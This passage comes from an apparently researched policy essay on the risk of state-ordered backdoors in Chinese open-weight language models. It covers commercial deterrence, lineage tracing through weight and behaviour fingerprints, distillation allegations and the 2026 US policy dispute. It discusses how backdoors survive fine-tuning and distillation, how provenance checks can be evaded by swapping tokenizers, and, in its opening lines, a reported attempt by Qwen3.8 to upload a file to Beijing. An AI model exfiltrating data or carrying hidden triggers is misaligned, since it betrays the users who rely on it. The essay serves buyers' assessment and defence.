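An audit too weak to clear a model can still discourage tampering, because the break-even chance of getting caught is so low. The audit in the earlier example catches 30% of backdoors, which hardly reassured a buyer but is twelve times the chance needed to deter this developer. This deterrence depends on customers believing the fault was deliberate, and that condition is hard to meet. Cohere published Qwen3.8's attempt to upload a file to Beijing, and researchers still disagree about whether anyone planned it.

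An order changes the sum, because refusing now has a cost too. Call it R. It could include licences, the home market or the managers' freedom. The developer obeys when

e × V < G + R

If a developer had a business worth $6 billion at home and $4 billion abroad, and officials could shut down the home business, it would obey an order to plant a backdoor even if exposure were certain and the state paid it nothing. It would lose $4 billion by obeying, which is less than the $6 billion it would lose by refusing. The imbalance is even greater for Alibaba, which earns most of its revenue in China.

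A developer that obeys an order to plant a backdoor may still hope the backdoor fails. Its engineers could deliver a trigger that seldom works and blame the difficulty of the task. The agency that gave the order would have to test the trigger itself, and it may lack the expertise. Commercial interests can therefore make an order less likely to produce a working backdoor, even when they can't make the developer refuse.

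### What Chinese developers could lose abroad

Foreigners use Chinese models widely, though many pay nothing. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for research that used a language model. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single family of models, 22.0% used Qwen and 8.6% used Meta's Llama. Much of this use is in China. Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of papers affiliated with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. The 9.2% figure is more relevant here because Chinese laboratories are less likely to abandon Qwen over a backdoor aimed at foreigners.

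A scientist who downloads Qwen sends Alibaba no money, so the weights work as a kind of advertising. Klein and Leffler treat advertising as a good sign, because a firm can recover the money it has sunk into its name only by keeping its customers. Free weights are a similar investment. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, described the plan as enlarging the market first and taking a share of it later. In his view, a Chinese company has to be open to get into the American market, because otherwise "people just don't accept your API", meaning paid access to models on the company's servers. Zhipu's flagship model was still closed in 2024, so distrust has already changed what at least one developer does.

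Sharma describes how developers earn money from open-weight models through paid services. Qwen leads customers to Alibaba Cloud, whose AI revenue helps justify about $17 billion a year in infrastructure spending. Moonshot's paid API revenue has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3, and Zhipu's cloud sales have grown even faster.

Licences are changing in a way that gives developers more to lose if a backdoor is found. Under DeepSeek-R1's permissive licence, an American cloud company could sell access to the model and owe DeepSeek nothing. K3's licence requires large hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot, which could lose their business over a backdoor. Some developers also keep their best models closed. Alibaba sells Qwen 3 Max only as a hosted service, and Chinese media reported in January 2026 that its managers, who wanted API revenue, had clashed with engineers who wanted to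 publish everything. A backdoor in the free models would put sales of the paid ones at risk.

Companies differ in how much business they would lose if a backdoor were found. MiniMax, which has many consumers abroad, needs foreign customers more than DeepSeek, which has been able to rely on its founder's hedge-fund money.

### What exposure has cost other companies

The best-known test followed Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, which showed that American agencies were collecting data from large internet companies. That August, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. He assumed they would lose 10% of the foreign market to competitors for the lower figure and 20% for the higher. He started from a survey in which 10% of respondents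 outside the United States had cancelled a project with an American provider. James Staten of the research firm Forrester, who counted a wider range of customers and services, thought the total could reach $180 billion.

Some customers left. The German government ended a contract with Verizon in 2014, and Cisco's orders from China fell by 18% in one quarter of 2013, which its executives blamed partly on the disclosures. But Amazon's cloud revenue rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. This doesn't prove Castro wrong, because nobody knows how fast revenue would have grown without the disclosures. In 2015 he and a colleague wrote that the losses would probably exceed his higher estimate. Later figures from Europe are harder to reconcile with lasting losses. According to Synergy Research Group, European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from over a quarter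 in 2017 to roughly 15% in 2022, and American companies gained most of what they lost.

Companies whose products had been compromised also kept most of their customers. Juniper's total revenue rose slightly in the year after it disclosed the unauthorised code in its firewalls, although its sales of security products fell. SolarWinds' renewal rate for maintenance contracts fell from a little over 90% to about 88%. Both companies could present themselves as victims of an intruder, which a developer that had planted its own backdoor could not.

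Crypto AG, the Swiss firm that the CIA secretly owned, is closer to that case. In the 1990s a salesman whom Iran had jailed as a suspected spy told journalists that he thought the firm's machines were rigged. About half a dozen governments cancelled or suspended their contracts, according to the CIA history that Miller obtained. Iran was not among them and soon resumed buying. The salesman was right, but the company stayed in business for another two decades.

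Huawei's experience was nearly the reverse. The United States is paying to remove Huawei's equipment from its networks, yet Sharma writes that there is no publicly confirmed case of a Huawei backdoor used for state espionage. If customers punish a company that nobody has caught and stay with companies whose products were compromised, punishment depends only loosely on whether a company planted a backdoor. That weakens the deterrent, because a developer that expects to lose its American customers anyway gives up little by planting one.

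Exposure might still cost a Chinese model developer more business than it cost Amazon. Moving a company's data and software out of Amazon's cloud takes months or years, and in 2013 the alternatives were poor. A programmer who reaches Kimi through a marketplace such as OpenRouter can choose another model in minutes. Sharma likewise calls a ministry that could retrain on an American model next quarter "a shopper". Customers who have built Kimi into a product would find it harder to switch, but the typical user of an open-weight model can probably leave more easily than a cloud customer could.

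### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

In October 2026 Moonshot gave up some of a new model's hacking ability for safety. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the text and practice environments used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping the model's general coding skills. The released model scored 81% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

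The scores fit that explanation. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, so the cuts took K3.1 Pro from above its competitor to below it. The cuts did not make K3.1 Pro harmless, since Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, which had scored 33.3%.

This is fairly weak evidence that Moonshot values trust. An act reveals something about a company's priorities if a company with other priorities would have found it too expensive, and this one seems to have cost Moonshot little. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. Most paying customers want code and have no use for working attacks.

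Moonshot also had other governments to please. In July, the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and the US Treasury was talking about sanctions. A week before the release, China's commerce ministry proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious software. Moonshot must have filtered the data before that draft appeared, since filtering comes before training, but it could have anticipated the proposal.

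The decision was about what third parties might do with the model. A company can care a great deal about that and still obey a secret order from the Ministry of State Security. A company under such an order would also want to look as responsible as possible. The episode does suggest that Moonshot will change its training under outside pressure, which is a minimum requirement for a commercial deterrent to work. But it doesn't show whether that pressure came from customers, Washington or Beijing.

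### Beijing's stake in a good name

The Chinese state has its own reasons to want foreigners to trust these models. Cheung and Wang argue that openness helps make up for China's shortage of computing power, because developers everywhere improve the published models and Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to them. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. Openness also serves diplomacy. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which is meant to widen developing countries' access to AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that adopt the models to accept the technical standards that come with them. Webster adds in Tech Policy Press that cheap open models undercut American companies' prices.

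One exposed backdoor would endanger the foreign profits of other Chinese developers too, because foreign governments would be unlikely to punish only the guilty company. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten Chinese developers each have $4 billion of foreign profit to lose, and that the state values a backdoor at $5 billion. If exposure would ruin all ten developers' foreign business, the state would risk losing $40 billion, and any chance of exposure above 12.5% would deter it. If only the guilty developer would lose its foreign profit, the state would risk $4 billion and would go ahead even if exposure were certain.

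Collective blame therefore gives the state more reason for restraint but gives companies less. Klein and Leffler note that when customers can't tell firms apart, one firm's bad product reduces sales across the industry, and each firm has less reason to maintain quality. Buyers do know Chinese developers by name, but if Moonshot could lose its foreign customers over something Alibaba did, its future profits are less certain and it has less to gain from protecting them.

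Beijing may also be willing to give up some foreign business for security. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. At a roundtable that China's highest court convened in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers of rules. Developers would only have to register basic open models, frontier models would need a security review, and models that touch on national security would mostly stay unpublished.

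The draft that followed on 16 October was milder. It covers 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), but excludes access through websites, apps and APIs, and it promises simplified licences for open-source exports. Anything already public is exempt. People in the industry had reportedly warned regulators about tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Thorbecke reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing isn't shutting off the supply but wants others to know it could.

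The draft suggests that officials consider the commercial cost, at least when the commerce ministry is deciding. A secret order to plant a backdoor would come instead from the security service, which would get the intelligence, while the losses would fall on developers, exporters and diplomats who might not know about the order. Before 2013, the United States had at least as much to lose from distrust of its technology, yet the NSA weakened an encryption standard. Outsiders cannot tell whether China's leadership controls its agencies more tightly.

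### When the deterrent works

Commercial interests deter both the developer and the state from planting a backdoor when the developer's foreign business is large and growing, many people are examining the weights, and the backdoor would be hard to explain away. For these reasons, a developer like Moonshot would probably refuse a bribe to put a crude trigger in its flagship model, and the state would have little reason to offer one.

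The prospect of lost sales can deter the state without deterring the developer. If a backdoor were found, a failing start-up with few customers abroad would have almost no foreign sales to lose, but the damage to other Chinese companies would be just as great. A single engineer who takes a bribe is in a similar position to the start-up, because the lost sales would not be his.

If the security service has decided that the intelligence is worth the risk, the developer's commercial interest is the only remaining deterrent, and it offers little protection. The developer can stall or do the job badly, but it can't safely refuse. Premise 3 is therefore mostly true for direct orders, the case that matters most to the argument from origin. American developers face the same temptation when an agency offers money, as the NSA reportedly did with RSA, but they can usually refuse an order and survive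 the consequences.

Neither party has much reason to hold back if exposure is very unlikely or the foreign business is already lost. In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm with no future sales has nothing to protect, so the last open release before a cut-off would deserve more suspicion than earlier ones. A war over Taiwan would end most of the foreign business at once, and triggering an existing backdoor would then cost very little commercially. But someone would have to plant it beforehand, in weights that foreigners could study for months or years while Chinese companies were still trying to sell to them. Commercial interests therefore deter developers from planting backdoors in peacetime, but this deterrent weakens as the people in charge come to expect a conflict.

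## What makes a fine-tuned, merged or distilled model Chinese

Premise 5 also requires that buyers can tell which models are Chinese. This is easy for Kimi K3, which Moonshot trained and published under its own name, but harder for the many models that other companies build from Kimi or Qwen. American companies sell some of these. According to Luria, the legal-software company Harvey built its new model on Kimi, and Thomson Reuters' in-house model is derived from Qwen.

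### Five tests of origin and four models

Policies usually classify a model by where its publisher is based. A buyer could instead ask whose base weights the developer started from, which models served as teachers, where the training data came from, or who runs the finished model. These criteria often give different answers for the same model.

AceReason-Nemotron-7B is a mathematics and coding model from the American chipmaker Nvidia. *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia trained it from an existing model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B, using only reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. This training raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 55.5% to 69.0%. According to Nvidia, DeepSeek had made the starting model by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning that its R1 model generated. Alibaba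 and DeepSeek, both Chinese companies, had therefore trained the weights before Nvidia did.

Pan and colleagues trained Cognition's SWE-1.7 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, using clusters across three continents. Cognition offers the model through its coding agent, Devin, on machines run by the American company Cerebras. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) and *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) describe later models trained from Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.

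DeepSeek did the reverse with its Llama-based versions of R1. In the fourth case, nobody changed the model. Microsoft offers Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code on its cloud platform, Foundry, and another American company, Fireworks, runs it. Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K2.7-Code* warns that customers' data will leave Microsoft's systems, but the data go to Fireworks, not to a server in Beijing.

| Model | Publisher | Base weights | Teachers | Training data | Who runs it |
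|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | American | Chinese (Alibaba) | Chinese (DeepSeek-R1) | Mixed, partly undisclosed | Whoever downloads it |
| SWE-1.7 | American | Chinese (Moonshot) | Allegedly American, for Kimi | Mixed, partly undisclosed | American companies |
| DeepSeek's Llama version of R1 | Chinese | American (Meta) | Chinese (DeepSeek-R1) | Mixed, partly undisclosed | Whoever downloads it |
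| Kimi K2.7 Code on Foundry | Chinese | Chinese (Moonshot) | Allegedly American | Undisclosed | American companies |

For three of the four models, whether the model counts as Chinese depends on whether we go by the publisher's home country or the origin of the base weights. The origin of the training data is hardly usable as a test, because every large model learns from text written all over the world.

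The right test depends on the buyer's worry. A buyer who fears that prompts will reach Beijing needs to know who runs the model, and can use Kimi more safely on Foundry than on Moonshot's own service. A buyer who wants a company to sue needs to know who published the model. The argument from origin is about hidden backdoors, so the relevant fact is whether a company that Beijing could compel has ever trained the weights. None of the five tests measures exactly that. AceReason and SWE-1.7 don't count as Chinese under the publisher domicile test, and DeepSeek's Llama version doesn't under the base weights test, although DeepSeek was the last to train it. A buyer who checks every company that trained the weights would count all four models as Chinese.

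### Merges and long chains of descent

Merging makes national labels even harder to apply. In its simplest form, a developer averages the corresponding weights of two models:

merged weight = λ × (weight in model A) + (1 − λ) × (weight in model B)

Merging an American and a Chinese model equally, with λ at one half, doesn't necessarily make the result half Chinese. Developers usually merge models that started from the same base, because otherwise their corresponding weights serve different functions. If two American companies each fine-tune Qwen and a third merges the results, both parent models have American publishers, but the merged model is still built on Alibaba's weights. λ doesn't measure risk either. Averaging could leave a backdoor intact or weaken it until it no longer works, and it would take testing to find out which.

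Cisco, the American network-equipment company, has published a yes-or-no definition of lineage. Two models are related if a chain of fine-tuning, merging, distillation, compression or copying connects their weights, however long the chain is. Sharing training data, a design or a tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces) doesn't count. For example, SemiAnalysis reports that Kimi K2.7 Code's configuration file names DeepSeek's V3 architecture. That alone doesn't make the two models related under Cisco's definition, and borrowing a design doesn't copy the trained weights, where a backdoor would normally be.

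The definition suits an investigator who has found a flaw in Qwen and wants a list of models to check. It works much less well for a ban, because a model with one Qwen ancestor ten generations back counts as much as a direct copy of Qwen, and descendants can never leave the group.

### Tracing a model's ancestors

Developers don't always name the model they started from. TechSpot's *US "vibe coding" startups soar in value* reports that Cognition said only that an earlier model, SWE-1.5, used "a leading base model". When users asked the model, it appeared to refer to Zhipu's GLM. Zhipu supported the guess, and Cognition did not comment. Users of Composer, a coding model from Cursor's maker, noticed that it occasionally wrote in Chinese. Such clues are weak evidence, because a model can pick up another's name or language from its training text, but they can be correct. Help Net Security's *Cisco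 releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* notes that Composer 2 was partly built on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two further phases of training, so Cursor did substantial work on top of Moonshot's release.

The weights themselves are better evidence. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two models trained independently end up with unrelated weights even if they share a design. Fine-tuning moves each weight only a little from where it started. An investigator can line up the weights of two models as long lists a and b and calculate

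similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which comes out near 1 for a model and its fine-tuned copy and near 0 for strangers.

Cisco uses this comparison in its Model Provenance Kit, a free tool for tracing lineage. The tool first checks the models' published specifications. If those are inconclusive, it combines the direct comparison with four other signals from the weights. Two come from the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text inside a model. The tool compares the embeddings' sizes and their positions relative to one another. The other two are the small scaling layers that fine-tuning barely alters, and how the overall size of the weights varies with depth. Tokenizers don't affect the score, because unrelated models often share one.

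Cisco tested the tool on 111 pairs of models, 55 of them related and 56 not. The tool classified 107 correctly (96.4%). It recognised every model in the test that one organisation had fine-tuned from another's weights, which is how AceReason and SWE-1.7 were made. Help Net Security reports that 98.1% of the tool's matches were real (its precision) and that it found 94.6% of the real relations (its recall), which implies about one false match and three missed relations.

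Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes. In one example, a developer had distilled a 12-layer model into a 4-layer one and halved the width of its layers, and in another, the developer had rebuilt the vocabulary for a specialised field. Such changes explain missed relations better than they explain a false match. A dishonest developer might also make them deliberately, since Cisco lists swapping the tokenizer among the ways to hide a model's parent. A benchmark made mostly of honest derivatives doesn't show how well the tool would work against someone trying to do that.

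False matches are also a bigger problem when searching for a model's ancestor than when comparing two models. The tool came with fingerprints of about 150 base models. If one unrelated pair in 56 produced a false match, checking a new model against all of them would turn up two or three wrong ancestors. The true rate is probably lower, because Cisco chose difficult pairs, but a single match should still be investigated before anyone makes an accusation.

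A customer who can reach a model only over the internet can't compare its weights with another model's. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* describes a method that compares outputs instead. It sends prompts to two models and checks whether their outputs are more similar than those of unrelated models. In tests on more than 600 models, 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, though, and Kimi K3 has 700 times as many.

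### Qwen's traces in Nvidia's models

Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked whether such traces remain after a company in another country retrains and renames a model. Their study, *Models don't have passports*, which Cisco and the company VAIL published in August, covered Nvidia's Nemotron family. The family makes a good test because Nvidia states which Nemotron models started from Qwen, which from Llama and which from its own weights.

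The researchers used Cisco's tool to compare weights across a catalogue of 184 models and VAIL's method to compare behaviour across 1,159. VAIL's method feeds each model the same fixed text, reads the scores the model assigns to every possible next word, and approximates the link between input and scores with a linear map. The model's fingerprint is the sizes of that map's eigenvalues, numbers that describe how strongly the map stretches its input along certain directions.

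For every Nemotron model, the researchers then found the 15 most similar models in Cisco's catalogue and the 100 most similar in VAIL's, and counted how many were Qwen models. They divided Qwen's share of these similar models by its share of the whole catalogue, so a result of 1 means that Qwen models appear as often as expected by chance.

| Nemotron models, by base weights | Qwen's share of neighbours, Cisco | Qwen's share of neighbours, VAIL |
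|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (22 models) | 28.1% (27 models) |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9% (9 models) | 20.4% (10 models) |
| Llama | 0.0% (6 models) | 3.9% (9 models) |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Among the nearest neighbours of the Qwen-based Nemotron models, Qwen models were 1.74 times as common as chance would predict by Cisco's method and 1.89 times by VAIL's. In Cisco's catalogue, about three of the 15 nearest neighbours were Qwen models, compared with about two expected by chance. Other Nemotron models with the same ancestry probably fill many of the remaining places. Google's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, had Qwen neighbours at about the chance rate or below it, and Meta's had far fewer. For all Nemotron models together, the ratio was 1.46 by VAIL's method and 1.27 by Cisco's, though Cisco's margin of error just includes the chance ratio of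 1.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether the order of the three groups could be due to chance. They shuffled the models' scores among the groups 100,000 times and counted how many shuffles produced an ordering as strong as the real one. The reported p-values of 0.00001 for Cisco and 0.00002 for VAIL mean that no shuffle did so for Cisco and one did for VAIL. These p-values somewhat overstate the evidence because shuffling treats the models as independent, but 16 of VAIL's 27 Qwen-based models belong to three product series.

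The two methods give different results for the models Nvidia trained from its own weights. The models' behaviour looks more similar to Qwen's than expected by chance, but their weights don't. Nvidia has documented using Qwen to generate training data, which Chang and colleagues suggest could explain the difference, though they can't distinguish this explanation from differences between the catalogues or from chance.

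A buyer can't use group averages to classify a single model by its neighbours. In Cisco's catalogue, the share of Qwen neighbours ranged from 7% to 33% for both the Qwen-based models and Nvidia's own. Comparing the model directly with a suspected parent is much more informative.

The researchers note that both catalogues are hand-picked and that the groups depend on Nvidia's documents being right. They also note that similar behaviour can come from shared data, teachers or goals as well as from inherited weights. The study didn't examine whether any model was secure, where its data came from, or whether Alibaba kept any access to it. Cisco goes further in its own summary, saying the research shows that a model's publisher and country don't reliably predict its lineage. Nvidia's documents had already shown that for these models. The measurements add that a trace of Qwen survives Nvidia's training,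 but they don't show how often country labels mislead buyers in general.

Cisco also has a commercial interest, since it stands to gain when customers stop trusting the names models are released under. Its product page, *AI supply chain security, AI lifecycle security*, offers to scan open-source models for backdoors, and an earlier version mentions "geopolitical risks" that traditional tools miss. Cisco's tracing tool is free and public, however, so others can repeat that half of the work.

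### Chinese models with American teachers

Chinese models may also be distilled from American ones. In September 2026 the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of training their models on the outputs of American models. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), puts the scale at billions of tokens (pieces of text) since late 2024 and calls distillation the core of these companies' development. The companies allegedly used resellers to hide their involvement and get around geographic restrictions. According to the agencies, Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and a significant amount from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

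The advisory's timeline conflicts with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have had later versions of R1 and V3 in mind, but distilling these two models can't explain how DeepSeek made the original R1, which it published in January 2025.

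If a model's origin depends on the models it learned from, and the accusations are true, Kimi K3 is partly American. SWE-1.7 would then be an American company's model built on Chinese weights that were trained partly on the output of American models. Cisco's definition probably would not treat Kimi K3 as partly American, because it counts formal distillation as descent but not training on text that another model wrote, and a customer of Claude receives mostly text. Read strictly, the definition would also make DeepSeek's Llama version a descendant of Meta's weights but not of R1, although it was trained on text that R1 generated. That seems a poor guide to behaviour, since CrowdStrike found R1's political bias, often in a stronger form, in one of the models trained this way.

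Few developers can claim to have trained a model without using other models' output. Microsoft AI (2026) comes closest. It pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 without any text generated by language models, and it tries to remove such text from the material it collects, which gets harder as AI generates more of the web.

American teacher models don't give the American government a hold over Kimi comparable to the one Beijing has over Moonshot, because Moonshot chose the questions, selected the answers and did the training. But the advisory does open one route for deliberate interference by recommending that American companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, to make the data less useful to whoever collects them. A company that followed this advice would be secretly putting faults into a competitor's training data, and anyone who later downloaded the competitor's model could inherit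 them. This is much less serious than planting a trigger, but it means that a fault in a Chinese model might have an American cause, which a buyer could not tell from the model's "Chinese" label.

### What passes through weights and through outputs

A developer that builds on another's weights inherits everything in them, including behaviour it doesn't know about, which further training may not remove. Chang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which researchers altered a model's weights so that a backdoor survived fine-tuning, and others from 2024 in which hidden behaviour survived reinforcement learning and training designed to expose it. The researchers built those backdoors deliberately, so the results show that backdoors can survive, but not that they usually do. Large gains in skill don't show that a backdoor has gone. Cognition raised its score on one coding benchmark from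 24.1 to 41.3 between SWE-2 and SWE-2.1, but if a backdoor's trigger never came up in training, there would have been no bad behaviour to correct.

A model distilled from another model's outputs mostly learns what the teacher does often. A student trained on thousands of R1's answers can pick up its political slant, style and coding habits. The student doesn't learn behavior that the distiller filters out of the training data. The White House warned in April that distillation can strip out guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and a company that keeps only useful answers has no reason to keep the refusals.

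A hidden trigger rarely passes this way by accident, because the teacher misbehaves only when the trigger appears. Suppose a company collects 800,000 answers from a backdoored teacher. To get 250 bad examples, the number that sufficed in the poisoning experiment Fedasiuk cites, the trigger would have to appear in about one prompt in 3,200, and a secret phrase would be far rarer than that. But if the teacher's owner also chooses the prompts, as DeepSeek did when it trained the Llama version, it could include the trigger as often as it liked. Chang and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which specially designed backdoors passed from teacher to student through distillation.

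For hidden backdoors, then, descent through weights deserves more suspicion than descent through outputs, and a descendant deserves less than its parent. Take the earlier invented figures, with a prior of 2% for a Chinese maker, 0.2% for an American one and a break-even point of 0.5%. If an American company fine-tunes the Chinese model, and s is the chance that a backdoor survives, the risk is roughly

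2% × s + 0.2%

The buyer can accept the result only if s is below 15%. Nobody has measured s for a backdoor that a capable state designed to survive, and the experiments give little reason to assume it is that low. A buyer who accepts the argument from origin for Kimi K2.7 should therefore be wary of SWE-1.7 too, unless Cognition's tests for inherited behaviour could have found a trigger that nobody had guessed.

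Premise 5 can therefore be used to identify a group of models, but only by tracing who trained the weights, and those models carry different degrees of risk. Buyers who download a model can often trace this themselves. Those who use SWE-1.7 through Devin know about Kimi because Cognition chose to tell them.

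## Who gains and who loses from distrust of Chinese models

Much of what buyers hear about Chinese models comes from companies with something to gain. CrowdStrike sells security software, Cognition sells a model built on Kimi, and Cohere competes with Alibaba. Any of them may be right, but buyers have to decide how much to discount what they report.

### Why an interested source may still be right

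Motivated reasoning is the tendency to accept convenient findings quickly and search inconvenient ones for mistakes, often without noticing. An executive who sells closed models may sincerely believe that open ones are dangerous, and a founder who saves money with Qwen may sincerely believe that they are safe.

Rejecting a claim because of its source is a mistake called the genetic fallacy. If OpenAI reported that a Chinese open-weight model leaked passwords, anyone could download the model and repeat the test, and OpenAI's motives would not affect the result. Those motives would matter more if nobody else could check the claim. An author's interest is indirect evidence that a claim is unreliable, much as a developer's country is indirect evidence that a model has a hidden fault, and both are less useful when there is direct evidence.

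How much to discount a report depends on how often its source would report a flaw that isn't there. The odds formula applied earlier to Qwen3-Coder's code gap can also be applied to a report. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a model writes worse code for American customers. A neutral tester would report this flaw 80% of the time if it existed and 10% of the time if it didn't, so its report raises the chance to 67%. A vendor that sells a remedy might run many tests and publish the worst result. If it would report the flaw 90% of the time when it exists and 45% when it doesn't, its report raises the chance only to 33%. But if the same vendor reports finding nothing, the chance falls to about 4%, slightly lower than after a clean result from the neutral tester.

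### Interests on both sides

How a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The same goes for others who take sides on Chinese models:

| Group | Gains more from | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Closed American developers | Distrust | Cheap Chinese models push down their prices |
| Security vendors | Distrust | They can sell audits, scanners and repairs |
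| Defence contractors | Distrust | They can sell vetted alternatives to the government |
| Politicians who favour a hard line on China | Distrust | A visible threat helps them win support |
| Chip makers and cloud companies | Trust | Every model in use needs chips and servers |
| Start-ups | Trust | They get cheap models that they can modify |
| Chinese developers | Trust | Foreigners buy their paid services |
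| Chinese state media | Trust | Their government wants the models to spread |

The table simplifies these interests. A security vendor gains when customers worry about Chinese models but keep using them, because few people will pay to scan a model that the government has banned. CrowdStrike, whose tests made DeepSeek look dangerous, and Palantir, a defence contractor, both signed an open letter in favour of open weights in July 2026.

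Nvidia's interest in open models may be growing. OpenAI and Anthropic, both big Nvidia customers, want to depend on it less, partly by building their own chips (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Companies that run open models could eventually replace them as Nvidia's main customers. American chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread (Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*).

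Few of these groups would suffer all the harm from their own mistakes. If distrust is misplaced, closed developers gain customers while other companies pay higher prices. Researchers lose too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). If trust is misplaced, a start-up keeps the money it saved by using Kimi, but its customers may suffer much of the damage from a backdoor.

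### The dispute of July 2026

On 20 July, four days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban cutting-edge Chinese models. According to anonymous sources, officials had already considered several measures in 2025, including Entity List designations, a security advisory and an order making American companies that host Chinese models liable for breaches. Colleagues who feared regulation would stifle innovation blocked all of these measures, but some of those colleagues had since left. One source described a plan to publicise potential backdoors instead of imposing a ban.

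The White House also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Moonshot denied the accusation. If Moonshot did copy Fable, American companies have a reason to be angry, but the copying gives buyers no evidence about hidden behaviour in K3.

Start-ups organised first, when the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump and other officials on 22 July on behalf of nearly 200 companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* quotes the letter's request for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide". Constantin's *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (2026) reports that the companies feared a ban would hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI.

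Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) quotes one founder's prediction that "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die" under such curbs. This seems doubtful because many users of open models can easily switch to another, although switching would be much harder for a company that has built its own model from Kimi's weights.

Two days later Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to share an industry letter. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, who asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports 235 signatories on 2 August, and the copy on Microsoft's website had more than 270 a day later.

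OpenAI most likely signed on Friday 24 July, within hours of the launch, although Axios places its signature and Google's over the weekend of 25 and 26 July. OpenAI isn't among Nvidia's original 25 signatories, but Forlini's account of that Friday describes an expanded list on Microsoft's website that includes it. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) also reports that OpenAI was on the list while Google was still missing, which suggests that, of the two, only Google waited until the weekend.

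Anthropic didn't sign, but on 27 July it published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that this had never been his goal. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

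The administration backed off from restricting Chinese open models in August. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* relays a New York Times report that officials had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese open-model developers. After the outcry, they concentrated on making American models more competitive. The administration's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models excluded open ones, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October officials had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over the distillation allegations, although Zhipu was already on it for other reasons.

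### What OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly asked for

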